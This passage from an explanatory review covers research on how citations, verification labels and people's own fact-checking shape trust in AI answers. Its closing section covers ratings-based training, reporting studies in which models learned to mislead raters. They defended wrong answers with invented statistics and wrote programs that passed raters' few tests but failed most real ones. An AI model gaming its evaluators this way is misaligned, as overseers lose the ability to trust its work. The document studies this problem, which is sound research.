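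The diabetes answer resembles paltering more than an embedded lie, because a rater could confirm every factual sentence in it. But a palterer usually lets the listener draw the false conclusion, while the chatbot states its recommendation openly, so the rater can examine it if she knows which question to ask.

### Lies that nobody can catch

Checking also changes which lies people tell. Tergiman and Villeval (2023) studied this in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, using a game in which experts knew more about an investment than the investors did. Investors could discover some lies afterwards, but other lies were deniable, meaning that no one could ever prove the expert had lied. For example, outside the experiment, a seller who says an investment usually pays off can blame bad luck when it doesn't.

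The same people played repeatedly, so experts in some versions of the game could build a reputation. When reputation mattered, they told fewer detectable lies and replaced them with deniable ones. In an earlier version of the paper, reputation had no effect on the number of deniable lies, so it is less clear whether these became more common or just persisted. Either way, the threat of exposure led experts to tell fewer lies that investors could detect, but it did not make them honest.

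This experiment is closer to real checking than the alibi studies, because investors learned that some announcements were false. Its result counts against relying on partial checks. If raters mark answers down only for wrong dates and figures, writers who care about the score have a reason to get those right but no reason to improve their reasoning. Careless and dishonest writers will then pass the same checks as careful ones, so a pass will no longer be evidence of sound reasoning.

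### Answers with no liar behind them

An AI answer can combine true details with a bad conclusion without any intent to deceive. Rogers says a palterer misleads "knowingly", and the experts in the market game chose lies they could deny. But a chatbot could produce the diabetes answer just by failing to adjust standard guidance for the patient. The model in the English medication reviews often made this mistake, and nothing in those reviews suggests a motive. Whether training on ratings can teach a model to do something more like paltering is a separate question.

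Under the verifiability approach, checkable details should be scarce around a lie because the liar fears exposure. A chatbot has no such fear, and it may be most exact where its reasoning is worst if its sources describe that part in the most detail. In the diabetes answer, the figures come from the trial that misleads the reader, so a rater who treated vagueness as the sign of a weak part would trust the trial figures most.

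Judges in the alibi experiments also had help that raters lack. They knew from the time of the burglary which two hours mattered, and the experimenters had highlighted those hours in yellow. A rater has to find the inference from "many adults" to this patient on her own before she can decide whether any of the facts she has confirmed support that inference.

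## Do citations and verification labels raise trust in AI answers?

Many chatbots now attach numbered links to their answers, and some interfaces add a count of "verified" claims. Most participants in the experiments below checked nothing themselves, so the results mainly concern details that carry a citation or verification label, and only occasionally details that participants confirmed.

### Adding links to a chatbot's answer

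Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where people could ask a chatbot anything. In March 2024, 303 participants each typed in ten questions. The site passed these to ChatGPT, cut the replies to three sentences at most, and asked participants to rate their trust in each one from 1 to 10. It randomly showed participants no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. Relevant citations were the top results of a Google search on the answer, and random ones were links that had come up for other people's questions. Because the chatbot wrote each answer before the site added any links, the links could affect only how readers saw it.

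Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Ding and colleagues separated relevant citations from random ones in a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

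Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors and group sizes, the estimated effect of random citations (0.13) is little more than one standard error above zero. The regression also counts ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The evidence is better for relevant links, which raised trust even though the same chatbot wrote the answers with and without them.

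The site displayed a link's address when a participant moved the mouse over its number, and Ding and colleagues counted this as a check. Participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had them, and they trusted those answers less. This doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because participants chose when to check. Ding and colleagues had predicted the result from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, which implies that people who already doubt an answer should be more likely to look at its sources.

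Another of their findings fits that explanation. Participants who found an irrelevant link showed no significant drop in trust in the chatbot's next few answers, although a drop would be expected if looking had damaged trust. But participants who looked at a random link trusted that answer about as much as participants trusted answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73). Random links may therefore raise trust in an answer only when nobody looks at them, although this comparison has the same self-selection problem.

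*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, reports a larger, preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search, but here too, reference links increased their trust in AI search even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting how confident the AI was in its statements lowered trust, however, even where the confidence was high.

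An invented link is a reason to trust an answer less, since a careful source wouldn't produce one. But a reader who hasn't opened the link can't tell that it's invented. If most links are genuine, she might reasonably take it as a good sign, though a weak one, because a chatbot with a search tool can attach links to almost anything, much as Ding and colleagues' website did.

### Citations in side-by-side votes

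For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked a question, saw answers side by side from two unnamed AI systems with access to web search, and chose the better one. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple requests for a fact.

Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the formula given earlier for reward models, letting features such as the number of citations contribute to each answer's score. They found that answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether this depended on the quality of the citations, they had a language model classify the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it.

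The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. In either case, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and some of the association probably has other causes. For example, systems that read more search results cite more pages and may also write better answers. One model won 63.9% of its contests in a version that read more search results, and 57.6% in a version that read fewer. The "irrelevant" class is also broad, including pages only loosely related to the claim and cases where the claim differs slightly from the page. A voter could reasonably like an answer with such citations.

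Even so, if voters had routinely checked the claims against the linked pages, the two coefficients should have been further apart. Voters may have looked at where the links led without reading the pages. They were more likely to choose answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles are often too broad or too out of date for the questions people asked.

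Researchers who judge scientific answers show a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two existing sets of comparisons in which the judges had access to the cited sources. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 by judges from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. Hou and colleagues counted each answer's citations and also measured how diverse they were, using the formula

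$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, and an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its advantage over the other answer on each measure increases by one standard deviation. The estimates hold the other measures constant, including the length of the answers and how much their content differs.

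| Measure | SciArena | ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between the citations and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

These judges preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. The two teams estimated different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the votes in Search Arena. If two answers have equally diverse sources, the one with more citations will often cite the same papers repeatedly. Miroyan and colleagues' count didn't separate repeats from new sources, so a preference for more sources could appear in their results as a preference for more citations. Both groups might prefer eight papers to two but not like seeing the same two papers cited eight times.

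This doesn't explain why irrelevant citations did so well in Search Arena. Differences between the judges may be part of the reason, since a researcher is more likely to recognise a paper that doesn't belong or to find a long string of references annoying. But Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether citations supported the claims, so their results don't show that experts would have penalised the irrelevant ones. A judge can notice a mismatch with the reference list without opening any source, for instance when an answer cites source 7 and the list ends at 6. The results are also correlational, and all 169 comparisons in ResearchQA are between the same two models.

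### When a source contradicts the answer

Sources can also help people to reject a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants could consult one prepared answer to each question from a fictional chatbot called Theta before giving their own. Each person saw eight of Theta's answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. The experiment was preregistered. For the wrong answers, the averages were:

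| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it | Confidence in their own final answer (1–7) | Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation reduced agreement with it by 10 percentage points. For right answers, sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. In this experiment, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

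Yet the same sources raised the rating of the wrong answer's justification by more than a point. The higher confidence is harder to interpret, since a participant who rejected Theta's answer could be confident for good reason. These studies may appear to conflict largely because they measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, which is closer to rating its justification than to deciding whether to adopt it. Sources might lead raters to score a wrong answer higher, even if they also made people who had to act on the answer more likely to reject it.

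This effect on ratings may be limited to answers without an explanation. When the wrong answer already had one, adding sources barely changed its justification rating, which was 5.44 with sources and 5.51 without. Most long answers include an explanation, so this condition is closer to what a rater sees. In this condition, explanations did more than sources to make a wrong answer look well supported.

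The quality of the sources probably matters even more. Kim and colleagues' sources were mostly accurate and relevant, so when Theta was wrong, its links often contradicted it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the linked information. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click, and about 20% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked.

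A source makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer if they open it and find that it contradicts the conclusion. Otherwise, it may only make the answer look better supported. Ding and colleagues' random links couldn't expose an error this way because they led to pages about something else. Good links for the five claims in the diabetes answer would only make the answer look better supported, because every page would confirm the claim beside it.

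Participants also missed contradictions they could have found without opening a link. In three of Theta's wrong answers, the explanation contained facts that disproved the conclusion. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Across the three answers, participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

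Kim and colleagues didn't add these contradictions on purpose, so the questions may account for some of the difference. But many people accepted a conclusion that contradicted the figures beside it. A rater who looked up both populations would have found them correct and could still have accepted the wrong answer, unless she divided one by the other.

### A label for verified claims

Readers have to check a linked source themselves, whereas a label such as "5/5 claims verified" indicates that the checking has been done. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of this kind, which they call Provenance Density. They prepared six short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others contained made-up details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, in an equally scholarly tone.

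Eighty-one people with no expert knowledge of these subjects each read three of the summaries. One had no mark, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel beside it that showed how many of its claims were verified. Participants rated how factual each text was, from 0 for completely fabricated to 10 for completely factual:

| Mark | False texts | True texts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
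| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without the panel, participants couldn't tell true texts from false ones. They rated the false ones slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance. With the panel, true texts scored 2.30 points higher and false texts 2.35 points lower than without it, and the gap between true and false was very large (d = 1.82). One participant commented that the measure of verified claims made them more inclined to believe a passage, while another took the AI banner as a warning.

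The choice of topics may have exaggerated these differences. Zhang and colleagues divided participants into three groups, and everyone in a group saw the same combination of topics, true or false texts, and marks. The 5.78 for unmarked true texts comes entirely from the summary about quantum computing, while the 8.08 combines one group's ratings of that summary with another group's ratings of the one about silk. If laypeople find quantum computing harder to believe than silk-making, some of the 2.30-point difference comes from the topic rather than the panel. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem with the false texts, because the only one that appeared with the panel was about matcha. They recommend repeating the experiment with every combination.

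A more important limit here is that the panel was always right. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use an accurate signal, so they gave every true text a full score and every false text an empty one. They then asked participants how factual each text was, which is what the panel measured. Participants who raised their ratings for a verified text were making sensible use of relevant information. This is belief in the marked claims, not spillover to claims that nobody had verified.

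Real labels would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also built a working version of the score, which they define for a text $T$ as

$$D(T)=(1-P)\times\tanh\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s}w(s,c)\Big)^{1.2}\right).$$

The software calculates it as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into factual claims $c$.
2. A web search finds up to three pages $s$ for each claim.
3. Each page receives a weight $w$, which is the reputation of its website multiplied by the cube of its match with the claim. The match is the share of the claim's distinctive capitalised words that appear in the search result. A page that matches half of them therefore keeps only an eighth of its weight.
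4. The software adds up the weights, giving extra credit to claims with several good pages, and the function tanh converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.
5. The chatbot answers the original question five times. The more often those answers contradict each other, the larger $P$ becomes and the lower the final score.

In the third step, a page that denies the claim may count just as much as one that supports it, because both can contain the same names. The match also leaves out plain numbers, because they don't start with a capital letter. If the diabetes answer had put 8,367 people in the trial instead of 3,867, the same search result would have matched it equally well. A high score therefore means that reputable websites mention the same things, which is much weaker verification than participants in the experiment had reason to assume.

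Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 chatbot answers, 41 of which another AI model judged to be false. They measured its performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the software's score marks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Without the consistency check in step 5, the density of supported claims was no better than chance at finding false answers (AUC 0.47, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.57). The full score had an AUC of 0.54, and the consistency check alone had an AUC of 0.60.

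The test was hard for density because 150 of the 200 questions came from a collection built around popular misconceptions, which many web pages support. Density might do better on ordinary questions. The other 50 questions, about recent events, can't show whether it would, because only three of the answers to them were false. The consistency check can't detect a mistake that the chatbot makes every time, such as always applying the general HbA1c goal to frail older patients.

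Better software could make the labels more reliable, but it would not help with the diabetes answer, because even a perfect system would correctly mark its facts "5/5 verified". Nobody in Zhang and colleagues' experiment saw a text with true facts and a bad conclusion. To test the effect of a true label on such a text, researchers would need to show people the diabetes answer with and without the label, and ask about the recommendation separately from the facts. If the label raised belief in the recommendation, trust in the facts would have spilled over to the advice. Running the same experiment with a sound recommendation would show whether readers could still tell good advice from bad.

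Zhang and colleagues worry that readers might stop reading the text and just look for the green bar. They suggest that future versions sometimes force people to verify something by hand.

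## What do people do when they check an AI answer themselves?

Most people say they check AI answers, but when researchers record their screens, few open the sources. This difference matters because confirmed details can inflate trust only among people who check them.

### Checking in surveys and on screen

In a survey by Ryser and colleagues in the winter of 2024–25, 38% of chatbot users said they always verify the output and 51% said they do so selectively. In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues asked Americans an open question about checking. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. Other surveys suggest less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

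In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded the behaviour of 12 undergraduates who were asked to study answers from nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge how accurate the answers were. The instructions didn't mention references. On every system, students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems that cited less accurate sources.

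These rates may understate how much students checked, because the paper doesn't specify whether they are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the rates are shares of references, a student who clicked on 12% of them would have opened about one per answer, which is a partial check. Still, larger experiments also found little clicking. Most of the 308 participants in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta never opened a source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites click rates of about 7% to 28% from earlier studies.

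The surveys and the recordings differ for several reasons. Ryser and colleagues count comparing an answer with one's own knowledge as verification, so someone who reads an answer and notices nothing wrong may honestly report having checked it. A quarter of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described comparing answers with other sources, often through a search engine, which a count of clicks on the chatbot's own links would miss. Many said they check when the result matters, and little depends on the answer to a laboratory question about why leaves change colour. Finally, some people overstate how much they check. A few of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verify, then admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries.

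People also check more when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge eight claims with the help of an AI verdict, and put two evidence documents behind buttons on the same page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The task may have encouraged this, since participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They also may not have read the documents they opened. But the low click rates elsewhere are probably due in part to the trouble of leaving the page.

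Warren and colleagues also randomly varied whether the verdict came with a written explanation. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

### What prompts a check and what ends it

Some people check only when something looks wrong. About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when a result seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants was more likely to verify an answer that seemed illogical, was hard to judge from personal knowledge, or would have serious consequences if wrong.

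Checking claims that seem suspicious is a sensible way to catch obvious mistakes. A strange claim that turns out to be right may even be better evidence that the source is reliable than an ordinary one. But people may not check an answer at all if nothing in it seems strange, and Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result could miss subtler errors. The diabetes answer would probably not alarm a lay reader, because its facts are correct and it recommends a familiar kind of caution about high blood sugar.

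In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, 22 participants looked for claims to check in an article about the film industry. They had a dataset of 1,724 films, an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder. Seven began by scanning the text for numbers, superlatives and comparisons. The other 15 let an AI pick out claims first, and usually added some of their own. The instructions asked for claims about data, so the study doesn't show that people generally prefer to check numbers.

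After Warren and colleagues removed source names from their evidence documents, some participants treated the mere presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible. They had no way to confirm the figures within the task.

In the film study, ten people tended to stop checking once a chart they had built clearly supported or contradicted the claim. One said that at that point, "I can confidently say that I've already verified it." Ten people, some of them the same, stopped when several tools agreed. Participants' confidence in the claims they marked as verified averaged 6.6 out of 7.

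Agreement between tools is useful evidence that a calculation is right. But if the checker and the chart both average the same column of the same dataset, they will agree even if the article draws an unsound conclusion from that average, so their agreement adds little support for the conclusion.

People can also stop checking a chatbot's answers. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used to check but had come to trust the answers with experience. Their trust carried over from answers they had confirmed to later ones they hadn't. This may be reasonable if the questions stay similar, but someone who has confirmed fifty answers about recipes has learned much less about how the chatbot handles questions about a relative's medication. These are recollections from a survey, so they don't show how much the earlier checks contributed to the trust.

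### Correct numbers with a misleading reading

The article about films contained three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the dataset couldn't settle. Participants judged true claims correctly 42 times out of 45. They judged misleading claims correctly only 15 times out of 29, and marked most of the rest as verified. Most of the errors came from one sentence, which used the fact that dramas have the highest average rating on the film website IMDb to conclude that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling.

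Anyone with the dataset can confirm that the average is correct, but the dataset doesn't record which films people would rather watch. IMDb ratings come from people who chose to rate a film, and fans of serious drama may give dramas most of their ratings. Suppose a million people watch a drama and rate it 7.5 on average, while ten million watch an action film and rate it 6.8. Ten times as many people chose the action film, despite its lower rating. An average also can't show that everyone shares a preference, because a film can score well while many viewers dislike it.

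So the statistic would check out whether the conclusion was true or false, and confirming it is no evidence for either. Looking it up does rule out a made-up statistic, but it can't show whether "universally" is accurate.

The form for recording verdicts may have made the mistake easier, because participants had to give a single verdict on a sentence that contained a true statistic and a bad inference. Fifteen of the 22 participants broke claims into parts or reasoned about statistical problems such as correlation and causation, and one noted "two claims within the claim". Those who didn't separate the parts had to decide which one the verdict was about. Readers of the half-truth posts faced the same problem when they rated a true premise and a false conclusion together.

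This is some of the best available evidence on details that people could confirm for themselves, but it comes largely from one sentence. The automatic checker did even worse on the misleading claims, getting 12 of the 29 right, and may have misled some participants. There was also no comparison group that judged the sentence without the dataset, so we can't tell whether confirming the average made people more willing to accept the conclusion or whether they would have accepted it anyway. Most participants were experienced with data, so less experienced readers might do worse.

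### When searching raises belief in a false story

A search can mislead more directly if it turns up support for a false claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans that tested this. Professional fact-checkers decided which of a set of popular news articles were true and which were false or misleading. Participants then judged the articles with or without searching online. The last column of the table shows how much searching increased the share of judgments that wrongly called a false or misleading article true.

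| Study | Comparison | People who judged false articles | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Random encouragement to search, within 48 hours of publication | 1,748 | 5.7 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 1,010 | 7.1 |
| 3 | As in study 2, but three to six months after publication | 982 | 6.6 |
| 4 | As in study 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 386 | 6.7 |
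| 5 | Random assignment to search on Google or not | 1,072 | 10.7 |

All five increases were statistically significant, though small (Cohen's d between 0.12 and 0.21). In study 1, the rate at which participants judged false articles true rose from roughly 30% to 36%. When participants used a seven-point scale, the effect wasn't significant in studies 1 and 5. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected an article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed theirs to "false or misleading".

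In studies 2 to 4, everyone judged the article a second time after being asked to search. Seeing the same claims again could explain some of the rise, since repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. Studies 1 and 5 don't have this problem because they compared separate groups.

In study 5, Aslett and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record the top ten Google results and rated the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess the reliability of news outlets. Searching was associated with more belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites did not differ in their belief from the group that didn't search.

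Aslett and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't show cause and effect. People got different results partly because they typed different queries, and they may also have differed in other ways. About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable results 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never returned any.

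Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. Searchers in both studies so became slightly better at telling true articles from false ones, although they also believed more of the false ones. In study 2, the gain for true articles was about 2 points and not clearly different from zero. The evidence doesn't support telling people never to search.

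However, the experiments show that lay checks don't reliably catch false claims. The choice of search terms may also matter when people check AI answers. A rater who searches for the diabetes answer's wording, "HbA1c below 7%", will probably find pages that give the general goal rather than the looser one for older people with several illnesses.

Later work has mostly refined this result. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyzed the same data in more detail and concluded that trust in a false article depends more on how people search than on whether they search. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people answered questions using a search engine or a chatbot, and those who checked more were no more likely to answer correctly, particularly on harder tasks. That comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may check more.

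One smaller study had the opposite result. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing misinformation, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. These viewers already leaned towards disbelief, though, so they may have searched for reasons to reject the videos. Searching seems to help or hurt depending on what people look for and what the search engine returns.

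### Tools that make checking faster

Better tools might spare people from having to find the right search terms. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans AI-written answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals. Some answers were simple, such as where a study took place, and others were lists or summaries, such as the study's main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, or an AI-written explanation.

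| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 60% |

The last column is a calculation from the two before it. If $A$ is the share of correct judgments, $C$ the share of answers accepted and $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted, then with 30% of the answers wrong

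$$f=\frac{0.3-(A-C)}{0.6}.$$

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different errors. By the same calculation, people with the AI explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for those with the full article and 84% for those with the paragraphs. They were worse at rejecting wrong answers, so their overall accuracy would have been much lower if more of the answers had been wrong. They were about as confident as everyone else.

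The instructions probably contributed to this, because they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. But Irons and colleagues had asked a model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. The explanation therefore worked much like a label from an unreliable checker, and the result applies more to details marked as verified than to details that people confirmed themselves. An AI that argued both sides might mislead people less.

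The three paragraphs seem the best of these aids for simple facts. People who used them saved time and accepted few wrong answers, but also rejected more right ones. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with the explanation. Their advantage over people with the paragraphs was smaller and not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, but the result makes sense because a few paragraphs may leave out a qualification that changes the meaning of a summary. For example, a tool that looks for words matching the diabetes answer could return good passages about the trial but leave out the advice for frail older people.

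### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned raters to confirm or not confirm some of an answer's facts and then measured how much they believed its separate reasoning. Aslett and colleagues controlled who searched, but asked only about the story as a whole. Irons and colleagues controlled which aid people used, but asked about each answer separately and didn't test whether confirming one raised belief in another. In the film study, every participant could confirm a number next to a bad inference, so there was no comparison group.

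A proper test would need to account for people who don't follow instructions, since some of those told to check will skip it and some of those told only to read will look things up. A plug-in like the one in Aslett and colleagues' fifth study could record who checked. Dropping everyone who disobeyed would be a mistake, because careful people are probably more likely to do as they are told, and the remaining groups would differ in more than whether they checked. The main comparison should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

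The effort of looking up five facts, or the good mood that may come from five successes in a row, could also raise trust. To separate these effects from the effect of confirming the answer's facts, another group could look up five true facts unrelated to the answer. If that group trusted the recommendation as much as the people who checked the answer's own facts, effort or success would explain the trust better than anything people learned about the source.

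The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. For an effect of 0.2, near the top of the range in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, that is about 390 people per group. For an effect of 0.12, as in their first study, it is about 1,090. Detecting whether the effect is bigger for bad reasoning than for good reasoning would take more people still.

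## What happens when these ratings train an AI system?

A rater who prefers the glipizide advice because its facts checked out has misjudged one answer. If her vote becomes training data, the mistake can pass to a reward model and from there to a chat model. No experiment has traced the effect of confirmed facts through both steps, but a simple formula shows what it could do.

### An illustrative formula

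All the numbers here are invented. Let $F$ be the quality of an answer's facts and $R$ the quality of its reasoning, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the ideal score is

$$V=0.6F+0.4R.$$

The rater looks up the facts and judges $F$ correctly, but she can hardly judge the reasoning. Her estimate of it is one-fifth what she can really see and four-fifths the fact score, which she uses to fill in the rest. She therefore gives

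$$S=0.6F+0.4(0.2R+0.8F)=0.92F+0.08R.$$

The weight on reasoning has fallen from 0.40 to 0.08. Her error is $S-V=0.32(F-R)$, so she overrates any answer whose facts are better than its reasoning and underrates any answer whose facts are worse.

In the example of the mother with diabetes, the answer recommending more glipizide might have $F=1$ and $R=0.1$, while the answer that suggests reducing it but misdates the trial might have $F=0.8$ and $R=0.9$. Their ideal scores would be 0.64 and 0.84, but the rater would give them 0.93 and 0.81 and vote for the more dangerous advice.

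Her votes also affect what training improves. Suppose each doubling of the effort spent on facts, or on reasoning, improves that quality by one step of fixed size. Dividing effort in proportion to the score's weights then gives the highest score. The ideal score puts 60% of the effort into facts and 40% into reasoning, while the rater's score puts in 92% and 8%. Compared with the ideal division, the rater's division raises her score by 0.38 steps but lowers the true quality by 0.56, so the developer would see ratings improve as the answers got worse. Training can produce this division without anyone choosing it, because it strengthens whatever raises the score.

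*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines the same kind of error more generally. The evaluation error is the average observed score, which a real evaluator gives to the part of a system's behavior she sees, minus the average true score, which an ideal evaluator would give to everything the system did. The paper cites *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) for showing that a system can get a higher score than it deserves by exploiting what the evaluator doesn't see.

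### When the effect would be small

The formula assumes that the reward model copies the rater's habits accurately, that other raters share them, and that training can improve facts without improving reasoning. The last assumption matters most because if better facts always came with equally good reasoning, $F$ and $R$ would be equal and the rater's score would be exactly right.

The effect also shrinks if raters can see more of the reasoning. A rater who perceives half of the reasoning's quality, and infers the other half from the facts, gives the reasoning a weight of 0.20. Training on specialists' ratings, or on problems whose answers software can grade, would help for the same reason.

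If every answer has perfect facts, $F$ cancels out of each comparison and the answers differ only in reasoning. The rater then ranks them correctly on average, but the gap she perceives is a fifth of the size it should be. With the same random noise in the votes, the company would need about 25 times as many comparisons to detect that gap.

A rater can reasonably base her reasoning score on an answer's facts at first, if answers with better facts really do have better reasoning. But training favours answers that pass her checks, so passing becomes weaker evidence, as it did with suspects who expected the detectives' call. Her trust may be justified when the ratings begin but inflated by the time the company releases the model, even though she hasn't changed her method.

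### Training on flawed approval

Training on people's ratings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

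| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

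Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so the extra approval went mostly to errors.

The programming task is the closest to a partial check, because the raters checked some of each program's behavior themselves. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests (34 on average). After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The raters weren't getting lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

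In the question task, the trained model became better at defending wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. One rater accepted an argument partly because it included statistics, which the rater can't have confirmed because the model had made them up.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their output was wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

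Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment produced much of the effect. The reward model in the question task was not given the passage, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and could reward only convincing arguments. The language model was trained on passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

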